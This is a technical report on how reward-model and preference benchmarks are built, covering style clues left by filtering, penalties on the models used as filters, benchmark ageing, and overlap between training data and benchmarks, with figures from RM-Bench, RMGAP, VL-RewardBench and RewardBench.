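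Filtering doesn't reliably remove such clues. If the filter models have learned to prefer boxed answers, they will get these mathematics pairs right and the filter will drop them. Otherwise, some will survive with the clue intact, and a later model trained on similar data can use it to pick the right answer.

Filtering can even reverse a clue, so that a feature that usually marks the better answer marks the worse one. This may be why the tiny Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat did so well on Chat Hard, where the rejected answers often look more polished. Benchmark builders can check for such clues. In VL-RewardBench, the differences in length between chosen and rejected answers centre on zero, so length alone isn't much help in picking the chosen answer.

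Another approach is to control style when writing the answers. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both answers to most prompts, so that the better one wouldn't stand out just because it came from a stronger model. For chat prompts, they took a correct answer and had GPT-4o insert a factual error. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and kept a right one and a wrong one. For harmful requests, a different model without safety training wrote the rejected answers.

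A small error can leave a reward model's score almost unchanged. In one example, a reward model gives 4.48 to a correct answer explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but only lowers the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score to 4.66.

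To measure this effect, Liu, Yao and colleagues made three versions of every answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They then compared each version of the chosen answer with each version of the rejected one. The table shows the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, on the chat pairs:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer concise | Rejected answer detailed | Rejected answer detailed, with Markdown |
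|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Detailed | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| Detailed, with Markdown | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

RM-Bench calls the average of the three cells below the diagonal Easy accuracy, because the chosen answer there has the more attractive style. The average along the diagonal is Normal accuracy, and the average above it is Hard accuracy. This model scores 93.3%, 72.1% and 18.6%, respectively. It usually picks the correct answer when the styles match, but it usually prefers a detailed wrong answer to a concise right one.

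This design makes some comparisons hard without discarding the easy ones. The best model overall in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct's scores rose instead, from 57.5% to 67.6% to 69.4%. A benchmark made only of the Hard comparisons would have ranked SOLAR first among the top 20 models by more than 13 points. Yet it scored lower than Skywork's model on the Normal comparisons, where style gives neither answer an advantage. SOLAR seems to have done well on the Hard comparisons partly because it gives plainer answers higher scores.

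Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast between two of their own reward models, one trained on their English data and the other on their multilingual data. The two models had almost identical Normal accuracies, at 85.7% and 85.4%, but the English model was 5.6 points better on Easy comparisons and the multilingual model was 8.9 points better on Hard ones. Testing on only the Easy or only the Hard comparisons would have made one model look clearly better, although the two are about equally good at detecting errors.

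RM-Bench controls for style but doesn't add new kinds of prompts. Its prompts come from public sets, including AlpacaEval for chat and MATH for mathematics. Liu, Yao and colleagues removed 286 AlpacaEval prompts that didn't depend on factual knowledge, since there would be no fact to get wrong. The chat pairs therefore test whether a reward model detects factual errors, but not whether it scores good jokes above bad ones.

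### Preferences that one label can't express

The better answer to a prompt often depends on who sent it, but a preference pair has one label, which implies that one answer is better for everyone. A lawyer and a teenager who ask what armed robbery is may want very different answers, and both answers can be correct. If a dataset contains only the question and one label, the label records the choice of one person or group. A filter can keep or drop that pair, but it can't recover the other preference.

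Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a test in which the best answer depends on what the user wants. They made it in four steps:

1. Take a prompt from a public dataset.
2. Have language models write four answers in different styles. Five scales define a style: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.
3. Have a model write four new prompts, each of which makes a different one of the answers the best choice.
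4. Rephrase each new prompt twice, to test whether a reward model's ranking depends on the wording.

In the armed robbery example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a formal and very short answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a casual and much longer one. The same pair of answers therefore appears twice, with opposite labels. A reward model that ignores the prompt and always prefers the same style will get exactly one of the two comparisons right.

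A model with a fixed favourite style would have a pairwise accuracy of 50% over all the comparisons and would pick the best of the four answers 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested reached 70.0% and 49.3% on these measures. The model with the top pairwise score is from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and another model in that series scored 97.8% on RewardBench. Recent reward models respond to what the user asks for, but much less reliably than their scores on older benchmarks might suggest.

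Rephrasing a prompt also changed how the models ranked the answers. The Skywork model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three versions of a prompt only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that ranked all four answers at once, was almost as accurate but kept the same order only 16% of the time.

RMGAP also has gaps. It has 1,097 sets of four answers, all in English, and language models wrote both the answers and the tailored prompts. People inspected only a fifth of the sets. Its five scales describe how an answer is written, so they leave out differences in culture and background. The safety prompts are all harmless, because models tend to refuse harmful requests in the same standard way, which leaves little difference in style to compare. *Omni-Reward* (2025) identifies a related gap in tests with images, audio or video, which had no unified way to check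 whether a reward model can follow criteria a user states in words.

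## Is a filtered benchmark fair to every model?

Even with correct labels and wide coverage, a filtered benchmark can give equally good models different scores. The benchmark is made up of examples the filter models got wrong, so they lose points on it. Models that make similar mistakes also lose points, though usually fewer.

### How selection lowers a filter model's score

As Bowman and Dahl pointed out, a model can do well on filtered items just by making different errors from the filter model. Suppose models A, B and C each get 80% of 10,000 pairs right, and the builder keeps only the 2,000 pairs that A gets wrong. A scores 0% on these pairs. B is a close relative of A and gets 1,200 of them wrong, so it scores 40%. C's errors are unrelated to A's, so it gets only 400 wrong and scores 80%.

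| Model | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on kept pairs | Accuracy on discarded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the filter model | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| B, a relative of A | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| C, unrelated to A | 80% | 80% | 80% |

B and C score one minus the share of A's errors that they repeat.

A reward model used as a filter will score zero again on the kept pairs, because its scores don't change between runs. A judge's verdicts can change, so it will get some of the pairs it failed by chance right the next time. Its score will be above zero but still too low.

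Most filters use a panel of several models. Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that a panel member's own vote can't raise its score if the filter keeps items that fewer than a set number of members get right. Replacing a member with an outside model changes whether the filter keeps an item only if the two models disagree on it and the other members' votes leave it exactly at the cutoff. In those cases, the member's vote keeps items it gets wrong that the outsider's vote would remove, and removes items it gets right that the outsider's vote would keep.

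The proof covers only the verdicts used for filtering, and the size of the penalty depends on the panel. Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels of models and applying published filtering rules to their stored answers. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, a model's own vote lowered its score by 4.07 percentage points in an eight-model panel and by 0.39 in a 96-model panel. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. Li also scored the eight-model panels on their answers to differently formatted BigCodeBench prompts. These answers were not used for filtering, but panel members still lost 1.24 points.

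This proof covers the all-fail rule, with a cutoff of one correct verdict. It doesn't cover the agreement-threshold rule, which also drops pairs that nearly every judge gets wrong, and dropping those helps panel members. But judges are more often unanimously right than unanimously wrong, so the rule will usually hurt them too. Suppose a panel is unanimously right on 700 of 1,000 pairs and unanimously wrong on 20, and the filter drops all 720. A panel member that got 850 pairs right has 150 correct answers among the remaining 280, or 54%. An equally accurate model outside the panel that got 670 of the dropped pairs right has 180, or 64%.

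### Eighteen models, each used as a filter

Phang and colleagues ran the broadest test of how the choice of filter model affects a ranking. They used 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters and four datasets: MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice commonsense reasoning tests, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They filtered each dataset with each model, using their version of AFLite, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

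For filtering, the researchers trained a model on a small part of the training data and used its representations. For testing, they trained a fresh copy on the full training data. They ran both steps three times and averaged the results. Any penalty for a filter model in this experiment therefore also applies to a separately trained model that starts from the same base.

Stronger filter models lowered the scores of nearly every model. After filtering with the strongest one, DeBERTa-RTD-Large, no model scored above 45% on MNLI, which is not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The effect was smaller on the two commonsense tests, where most models stayed well above chance even with the strongest filters.

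The weakest models were a partial exception, doing slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter models got stronger. One explanation Phang and colleagues offer is that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak filter model removes the items on which those rules work and leaves the exceptions, on which other weak models do worse than chance. A stronger filter model gets many of the exceptions right, so it removes them.

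The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to another, even among models that did not share a base with the filter. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters scrambled the ranking. On the commonsense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

When the researchers filtered the dataset with a model's own base, that model almost always fell several places from its rank on the full dataset. No model rose, and the only ones that didn't fall several places were the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

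### Bias or noise near chance?

Phang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the unstable rankings. Filtering may produce tests that are unreliable for comparing models, or it may leave items so hard that every model is close to guessing. On the most strongly filtered MNLI and SNLI sets, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. Many models were nearly tied even before filtering, with seven scoring between 89.1% and 90.8% on the full MNLI set.

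Noise probably explains much of the general reshuffling, because the order changed most where scores were closest to chance. It doesn't explain why models fell after filtering with their own base model, because random variation would tend to lower the best models, which have little room to rise, but would also raise some in the middle and lower half.

Li found evidence of both effects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its builders removed questions that more than half of eight filter models answered correctly, then reviewed the rest. Four of the eight belonged to the Llama-2 family. Li compared model rankings on all the original questions with rankings on those that remained, starting with five of the filter models and 70 systems unrelated to the eight.

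Filtering changed the order of 261 of the 2,775 pairs of models, while random subsets of the same size changed only 16 to 39. But many of the models had fallen to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 31 unrelated systems that had scored below 40% on the full set of questions scored 24% to 27% on the remaining ones. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the remaining questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, within the 1 to 8 expected from random subsets.

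Li then added 79 models derived from the filter models. This time, 36 pairs of models changed order by more than chance could explain. In every pair, the model that lost its lead was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

On the remaining questions, the filter models did 1.68 points worse on average than unrelated models of similar ability. Llama-2-13b did 5.36 points worse, while Yi-6B did 1.06 points better. These figures combine the effects of the filter and the builders' later review, which the data don't separate. The pattern still suggests that filtering mostly adds noise among weak models, and that the models most like the filter models also score systematically lower.

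### Filter models on VL-RewardBench

VL-RewardBench allows a rough comparison of filtered and unfiltered preference pairs because its builders filtered only two of its three categories. The table shows the accuracy of one filter model, two models related to the filter models, and two models from other families.

| Model | Relation to the filter models | General (filtered) | Hallucination (filtered) | Reasoning (not filtered) |
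|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Filter model | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B-ov | Another version of a filter model | 32.2 | 20.1 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Larger version of a filter model | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Different family | 28.0 | 22.4 | 56.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | Different family | 35.6 | 41.1 | 59.0 |

Qwen2-VL-7B had failed by majority vote on every pair in the filtered benchmark. Its 19.1% score on hallucination therefore comes from verdicts that changed when Li, Wei and colleagues ran it again with five votes per pair instead of three.

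Qwen2-VL-72B leads the smaller Qwen model by 6.9 points on reasoning and by 13.7 on hallucination. The wider gap on hallucination could come from a penalty on the smaller model, which was used as the filter, or from the larger model being especially good at spotting invented objects. Filtering may also have lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score if it shares errors with the smaller model.

Comparisons with other model families don't settle the question. InternVL2-8B is about the same size as Qwen2-VL-7B and beats it by 22 points on hallucination but only 8 on reasoning, which suggests a large penalty. The comparison with Phi-3.5-Vision, which played no part in the filtering, suggests almost none. Phi-3.5-Vision's accuracy is 34 points lower on hallucination than on reasoning, compared with 32 points lower for Qwen2-VL-7B. It leads Qwen2-VL-7B by only 3.3 points on the hallucination pairs, which could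 be chance.

These results fit the builders' view that they had found a weakness common to many vision-language models. But the results can't show how much extra accuracy the filter models lost, because the filtered and unfiltered pairs also differ in topic, in which models wrote the answers, and in how people checked the labels. A better test would compare each model's accuracy on filtered and random hallucination pairs from the same pool, to see whether it falls further for the filter models than for equally good models that weren't used in filtering.

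### What a score below 50% means

A model that guessed on the 749 hallucination pairs would almost always score between 46% and 54%. Qwen2-VL-7B scores 19.1%, so it consistently prefers the rejected answers on these pairs. But the filter kept fewer than 4% of the pairs in the source pool, so a model that fails on nearly all of the kept pairs could still judge most of the pool correctly. The low score therefore doesn't show that Qwen2-VL-7B is worse than guessing as a judge in general.

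It would also be a mistake to reverse such a judge's verdicts. Its score on the hallucination pairs would rise to about 81%, but every correct verdict on ordinary pairs would become an error.

We also can't tell from a low score alone whether a model scored worse because it was used as a filter. Phang and colleagues found a clearer sign in ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to mislead a particular model. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds, and it scored well below chance on them, while most models scored about at chance. But on VL-RewardBench, several models outside the panel also score far below chance.

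Scores below 50% can affect the results of other experiments too. Li, Wei and colleagues tested whether judges improve when they vote several times on each pair. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, but Qwen2-VL-72B's fell by 1.7 points between one vote and five, and Molmo-72B's fell by 2.6. They conclude that extra votes can make some judges worse. Filtering may be part of the reason, since it leaves many pairs on which a judge usually prefers the rejected answer, and majority voting makes it choose that answer even more often. The same judges might benefit from voting on unfiltered pairs.

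### Larger and more varied panels

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, or weighting items by how many of the models select them, so that the penalty doesn't fall mostly on one model. They note that this would cost much more to run.

A bigger panel helps most when each vote has little influence. On BigCodeBench, where the rule kept tasks that fewer than half the panel solved, doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty for a model's own vote. Under the all-fail rule, every panel member scores zero on the verdicts used for filtering, no matter how many models the builder adds.

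A panel's mix of model families matters as well as its size. On BigCodeBench, Li compared eight-model panels that had four members from one family with panels that had only one member from it. Non-voting models from that family scored 0.66 points lower on the tasks selected by the four-member panels, relative to similar models from other families. The effect is small, but Li also found that the loss caused by relatives' votes didn't shrink as random panels grew, because larger panels included more relatives.

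By this standard, VL-RewardBench's panel was narrow, since three of its four models were versions of LLaVA. The MMRB2 panel was more varied, but five of its nine judges were Google models. It included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, which now leads the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by 1.1 to 3.9 points on the three filtered tasks and by 9.3 points on the unfiltered reasoning task. If being used as a filter model had greatly lowered GPT-5's scores, we would expect the gap to be larger on the filtered tasks, though the tasks differ in other ways.

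Builders can test for such a penalty by rebuilding the benchmark with different models. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), a system in which language models write tests of code security, made 40 alternative test scenarios with an entirely different set of models. The two versions ranked models similarly, with a correlation above 0.9. Using models that had helped build neither version as a control, the study found no systematic bias for or against the models that built each one. The system doesn't select scenarios by those models' failures the way an all-fail filter does, so this is only weak evidence that filtered benchmarks are fair. The same check would work for preference pairs. A builder could filter one pool with two separate panels of models and see whether each panel's models do worse on their own subset than on the other's.

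### Reporting filter models separately

The simplest remedy is to leave the filter models out of the ranking or list them separately. Phang and colleagues similarly advise against using filter models to measure how difficult a filtered dataset is. These models score low partly because the examples were chosen for being hard for them, so their scores would make the test look harder than it is for other models.

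Models related to the filter judges are harder to exclude, because many reward models start from the same few base models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was one of MMRB2's nine filter judges, and three of the specialized reward models that Hu and colleagues tested, HPSv3, EditReward and UnifiedReward, were trained from it. Excluding them would remove some of the models that benchmark users most want to compare. The filtering may affect them less than it affects their base model, since training on preferences changes which errors a model makes. EditReward, for instance, scores 67.2% on single-image editing, compared with 57.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

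Li recommends that builders publish the panel's members and their model families, the exact filtering rule (including how it treats ties), and every model's verdict on every item. Readers could then see which scores to treat with caution. They could also use the verdicts to work out how removing one model from the panel would change the benchmark.

Confidence intervals address a different problem. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks, and 935 of 11,628 pairs of models rank differently on it than on the full test. Random subsets of 148 tasks produce between 615 and 975 such changes, and Li found none that was statistically reliable. With intervals, readers would know not to take these small differences seriously.

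Confidence intervals don't correct the selection effect, however. The 95% interval for Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on hallucination pairs runs from about 16% to 22%. It describes uncertainty about how the model would do on more pairs selected in the same way, but not how its score would change if other models had been used to select the pairs. To measure that change, a benchmark builder has to repeat the filtering with different panels of models.

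### How filtered sets age

A filter selects pairs that were hard for particular models at a particular time, and later models may score well on them. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions released in early 2025, were very low at first because its organizers rejected any question that the leading models they tried could answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

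In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied a looser filter to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. In May and June 2026, they tried each candidate question four times on each of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. They then built groups of four closely related prompts around such questions, 544 prompts in total.

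By November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Scores could be this high even if models had not improved much in five months. If each of the five original models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, with independent errors, there would still have been a 64% chance of at least one failure in the 20 attempts. A filter this loose can keep many questions that models already answer correctly almost every time.

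The set still separates the best models under a stricter measure, which requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. The top five score between 80.5% and 92.4% on this measure, averaging 85.8%. A preference benchmark could similarly require a judge to pick the better answer in both orders and for several wordings of the prompt. But the remaining mistakes cover a narrower range of skills. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, so further gains will mostly reflect progress in visual perception.

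Builders can also renew a benchmark by adding new items. Rojas reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026) that Google DeepMind launched the exam with a three-week public competition offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models still get wrong. Each change makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, unless the builder retests earlier models or keeps some items fixed.

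Renewing the benchmark can also bring back the selection effect. If a builder uses the errors of today's best models to select new pairs, those models are penalized, and a new model may overtake them partly because it wasn't on the panel. Filtering with older models that no longer need ranking would avoid penalizing current models for their own votes, but models descended from the older ones may still lose points, and the new pairs may be too easy.

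## How do training data and benchmarks come to overlap, and how much does it change scores?

Public preference data can cause contamination even if no developer copies the benchmark. Contamination usually raises the scores of the models it affects, while filtering tends to lower the scores of the models used as filters.

### Routes into the training data

Training data and benchmarks can overlap when someone builds a benchmark from a public pool of preference pairs and another team trains a reward model on the whole pool, including the benchmark's pairs. The pool's publishers made it for training, and the team may have downloaded it before the benchmark existed.

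Two datasets can also overlap because they share a source. UltraFeedback circulates both in its original form and in a "binarized" version, which reduces its ratings to pairs. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) describes an experiment that used both versions, along with HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. The researchers set aside 24,806 pairs for a final check, but had to remove 2,245 (9%) because the same prompts occurred in the data for training and earlier tests. Datasets with unrelated names can also share a source. Most prompts in HelpSteer2 come from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users posted online, and UltraFeedback contains ShareGPT prompts too.

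A language model can also reproduce prompts from its own training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), researchers gave OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, only the formatting markers used in chat training. Many of the texts it produced were identical or very close to its training examples. If a developer uses such a model to write new training prompts, some may be copies of old prompts that also appear in a benchmark.

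Finally, benchmark items can enter a training set directly. A developer may include them by mistake, or a user may paste them into a chatbot whose conversations later become public. Checks for identical text miss items that someone has paraphrased, according to research cited in *BAITBENCH* (2026).

Scores can rise even when the training data and benchmark share no text, if developers test many versions of a model on one benchmark and keep the best. Liu and colleagues faced this problem with their first Skywork reward models in 2024. They filtered their training data further, then added 20,000 selected pairs from the Magpie data they had discarded, which raised their best RewardBench score to 96.8. They held that model back for more testing and acknowledged that the score might reflect overfitting rather than a better reward model.

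### Prompts, answers and labels

Training data and a benchmark can share a prompt, answers or a label. For example, a benchmark prompt might ask for a function that returns the largest number in a list, with two programs as the answers to compare. A reward model may have trained on the same prompt with two other programs. That could teach it something about the task, but not which of the benchmark's two programs is better. If it trained on the same two programs with the same label, it could get the pair right from memory. If the training data had the opposite label, perhaps because the benchmark's builder later corrected a mistake, relying on memory would make it choose the wrong program.

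Most overlap checks compare only prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how Ai2 trained a family of open chat models, explains that developers often generate new answers to old prompts, so comparing answers could miss the overlap. But a matching prompt is weak evidence that a reward model has seen the test pair.

### How Magpie prompts matched RewardBench

Skywork trained its first reward models on about 82,000 preference pairs, all from public datasets, and one of the models took first place on RewardBench. The RewardBench team then told Skywork that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

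Nearly three quarters of the pairs came from Magpie, a family of datasets written entirely by language models. Researchers make Magpie data by giving a chat model the markers that normally surround a user's message, without the message itself. The model writes a plausible request and then answers it. For the version Skywork used, the model wrote five answers to each request. ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected ones.

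*MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, a note by Lambert, reports that 4,957 of the 27,785 pairs in Magpie Ultra, the part written by Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, had prompts that matched RewardBench. Lambert wrote, "I would never expect a Magpie dataset to be contaminated." This way of getting new prompts looks safe because nobody supplies the requests.

Lambert suspects that Meta trained Llama on some of the prompts in RewardBench. Meta could have done so without using RewardBench itself, because LLMBar, one of RewardBench's sources, took some of its prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set. A model trained on Alpaca could therefore reproduce prompts that are also in RewardBench. Meta hasn't published Llama's training data, so Lambert's suspicion is unconfirmed.

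### One shared run of seven words

Lambert published the script that found the matches. It works as follows:

1. Take every RewardBench prompt and the first user message of every training pair. Ignore the answers.
2. List all the runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words in each prompt, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and one-letter words.
3. For each test prompt and training prompt, count the runs that occur in both. This count is the overlap score.
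4. Treat the two prompts as a match if the score is above zero.

Two prompts match if they share a single run of seven words. Any shared run of 13 words contains shared runs of seven, so longer runs affect the score but not whether the prompts match.

The score measures how much text two prompts share. A shared passage of L words, where L is at least 13, contains L − 6 runs of seven words, L − 7 runs of eight, and so on down to L − 12 runs of thirteen, which gives a score of 7L − 63. The strongest match in Lambert's note is a request to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Its score of 2,128 corresponds to an unbroken passage of 313 words. The next two prompts ask the model to act as a novelist and as a generator of TikTok advertising keywords, with scores equivalent to passages of 59 and 51 words. These matches are clearly copies of the same prompts.

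Liu and colleagues ran the script on their own data and on two other popular collections. One of these, Preference 700K, combines eight public sources, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 (cleaned) | 460 | 445 |

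Preference 700K matches 800 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts (27%), more than Skywork's data does. For version 0.2, Skywork's developers removed the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra but kept those from their other sources, which they considered probably harmless. This removed 92% of the matching training prompts but reduced the number of matched test prompts by only 32%, because a test prompt still counts as matched if even one matching training prompt remains.

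The script may also count some test prompts more than once, because the published version checks Skywork's source datasets one at a time and lists a test prompt again for each source with a match. The number of distinct prompts could therefore be lower than 673.

### How many of the matches were boilerplate?

Of the 673 matches, 233 were mathematics prompts and 297 were code prompts. Together they make up 79% of the matches, although mathematics and code account for only 48% of RewardBench. Problems in these subjects often share stock phrases. Consider two invented ones:

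- Find the sum of all positive integers less than 50 that are divisible by 7.
- Find the sum of all positive integers whose squares end in 1.

The two problems begin with the same seven words, so the script would match them, although solving one doesn't help with the other. Many such accidental matches were possible in Skywork's data, because the developers deliberately took a larger share of Magpie's mathematics and code than of its other topics. Half of the Magpie pairs they used were about mathematics.

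RewardBench uses the same 164 programming problems in six languages, and each language had between 44 and 53 matches, so the 297 code matches probably come from about 50 problems, each counted up to six times. The opening instruction to write a function probably didn't cause the matches, since it would have matched nearly all 164 problems. The shared words were more likely in the descriptions of particular problems, but they could still be a stock phrase about a list of integers.

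Neither Lambert nor Liu and colleagues report how many matches are boilerplate. A stricter rule would help separate these from copies. *Tulu 3* uses runs of eight tokens, which are words or parts of words, and requires more than half of the test prompt's tokens to lie in runs shared with the same training prompt. By that rule, the two invented problems don't match. The rule can't distinguish a copied problem from the same problem with different numbers, but the *Tulu 3* researchers wanted to catch both.

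*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counts two prompts as overlapping if they are identical, or if they share both a run of words and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a named person. This rule removed only 27 of 12,999 training prompts. A tool described in *Olmo 3* (2025) also tries to distinguish between text derived from a test item and the source material for that item. The distinction matters because a training set can match a benchmark when both contain text copied from an older source, as RewardBench's links to Alpaca show.

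### Scores rose after the cleaning

Liu and colleagues retrained both Skywork models on version 0.2 of the data, which removed the overlap, and both average scores rose, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, removing it should have lowered them. The table compares the score changes with the share of each category that had matches in version 0.1.

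| Category | Test prompts with a match | 8B model, before and after | 27B model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 10% | 95.8 → 94.7 | 95.8 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 9% | 87.3 → 88.4 | 91.4 → 89.9 |
| Safety | 9% | 90.6 → 92.7 | 92.0 → 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 37% | 96.2 → 96.7 | 96.1 → 98.1 |

Reasoning had by far the most matches, yet both models improved on it. The developers also tried removing every matching pair, including the 445 left in version 0.2, and got almost the same results.

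They suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. They saw no obvious difference between the removed prompts and the others, but they hadn't yet examined the answers, where such a conflict would appear. The idea is plausible because ArmoRM labelled the Magpie pairs by choosing between answers from the same strong model. On a mathematics problem, both answers could be correct, so the label might reflect only style.

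A simpler explanation is that the overlap could do little to inflate scores because it was in the prompts. Llama 3.1 405B had written new answers to them and ArmoRM had labelled those answers, so the training data didn't show which of RewardBench's answers was better. The small gains could then be chance, since the standard error on 2,985 pairs is nearly half a point at these scores and retraining adds some variation.

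Results from Preference 700K support the same conclusion. The dataset had more matches with RewardBench than Skywork's data did, but when Liu and colleagues trained the same two base models on it, the models scored only 86.9 and 88.1. The datasets differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the overlap, but shared prompts weren't enough to produce a high score.

### RLAIF-V and VL-RewardBench

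VL-RewardBench gives a different result because its builders took whole pairs from public pools, including RLAIF-V, which developers also use to train vision-language reward models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found 326 of the benchmark's pairs in RLAIF-V's training set by searching for identical prompts and nearly identical images, using short digital fingerprints to compare the images. This check doesn't show how many of the 326 also have the same answers and label, but many probably do, because the builders took whole pairs from RLAIF-V.

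On the 326 pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, while models not trained on it scored 60% to 64%. On the other 921 pairs, the fine-tuned models scored no higher than the others.

The overlapping pairs make up 26% of the benchmark, so an advantage of 16 to 20 points on them adds between 4.2 and 5.2 points to the overall score. That is enough to change the order of leading models such as Proxy-GRM and VL-MDR, which are about two points apart.

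The effect on the macro average is smaller. If all 326 pairs are among the 749 in the hallucination category, an 18-point advantage on them raises that category's accuracy by 7.8 points. The category counts for a third of the macro average, which therefore rises by 2.6 points.

The paper also gives overall and clean scores for three versions of the same small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. In one, the full language model was fine-tuned on 15,000 RLAIF-V pairs. In the other two, only a small scoring layer was trained, either on RLAIF-V or on image captions from the web paired with copies that get one detail wrong, such as a colour or a number. The accuracies in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

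| Training | All 1,247 pairs | 921 clean pairs | 326 overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, RLAIF-V | 73.5 | 72.7 | 76 |
| Scoring layer, RLAIF-V | 66.0 | 67.2 | 63 |
| Scoring layer, edited captions | 70.9 | 74.7 | 60 |

The fully fine-tuned model leads the caption-trained one by 2.6 points on the whole benchmark but trails it by 2.0 on the clean pairs. The 2.0-point gap is small enough to be chance, but the 16-point lead on the overlapping pairs is too large for that.

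The first row alone understates the effect of contamination. Removing the overlapping pairs lowers the fully fine-tuned model's score by only 0.8 points, but these pairs are harder than the rest for models that haven't seen them. Removing them raises the caption-trained model's score by 3.8 points, so the fully fine-tuned model loses 4.6 points relative to it. A score on the clean pairs is therefore meaningful only when compared with other models' scores on the same pairs.

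The middle row shows no benefit from the overlap. The scoring layer has only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, which leaves little room to memorize particular pairs. The amount by which contamination raises a score depends on what the data contain and how much of the model can change in training.

Memorization may explain only part of the advantage of full fine-tuning. Pairs from one source tend to have similar images, questions and errors, so training on RLAIF-V might also help with RLAIF-V pairs the model has never seen. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping a random part of RLAIF-V out of training and comparing the model's accuracy on seen and unseen pairs.

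The 921 remaining pairs are known to be clean only with respect to RLAIF-V. The benchmark also draws on four other preference datasets, and a model trained on any of those needs a separate check. Benchmarks with newly collected answers seem to overlap less with training data. The same audit found 18 overlaps between RLAIF-V and the 4,711 released pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, and an 18-point advantage on those would raise the overall score by less than 0.1 points.

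### Benchmark prompts in public chat logs

Ai2 found many benchmark prompts in the public datasets it considered for *Tulu 3*. The table shows some of the largest overlaps, measured by the stricter eight-token rule.

| Public dataset | Benchmark | Share of benchmark prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | HumanEval | 17.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | MMLU | 10.3% |
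| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| Open Assistant 2 | AlpacaEval | 18.3% |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| Daring-Anteater | MATH | 30.7% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% |

LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT consist of real conversations with chatbots, which tend to include well-known test questions because people often try these on new chatbots. The largest overlap in the full list is between LMSYS-Chat-1M and a set of prompts for getting around chatbots' safety training, 90.3% of which had a match. Benchmarks can also reuse prompts from training data. Some of AlpacaEval's prompts came from Open Assistant, which probably explains much of the overlap between the two.

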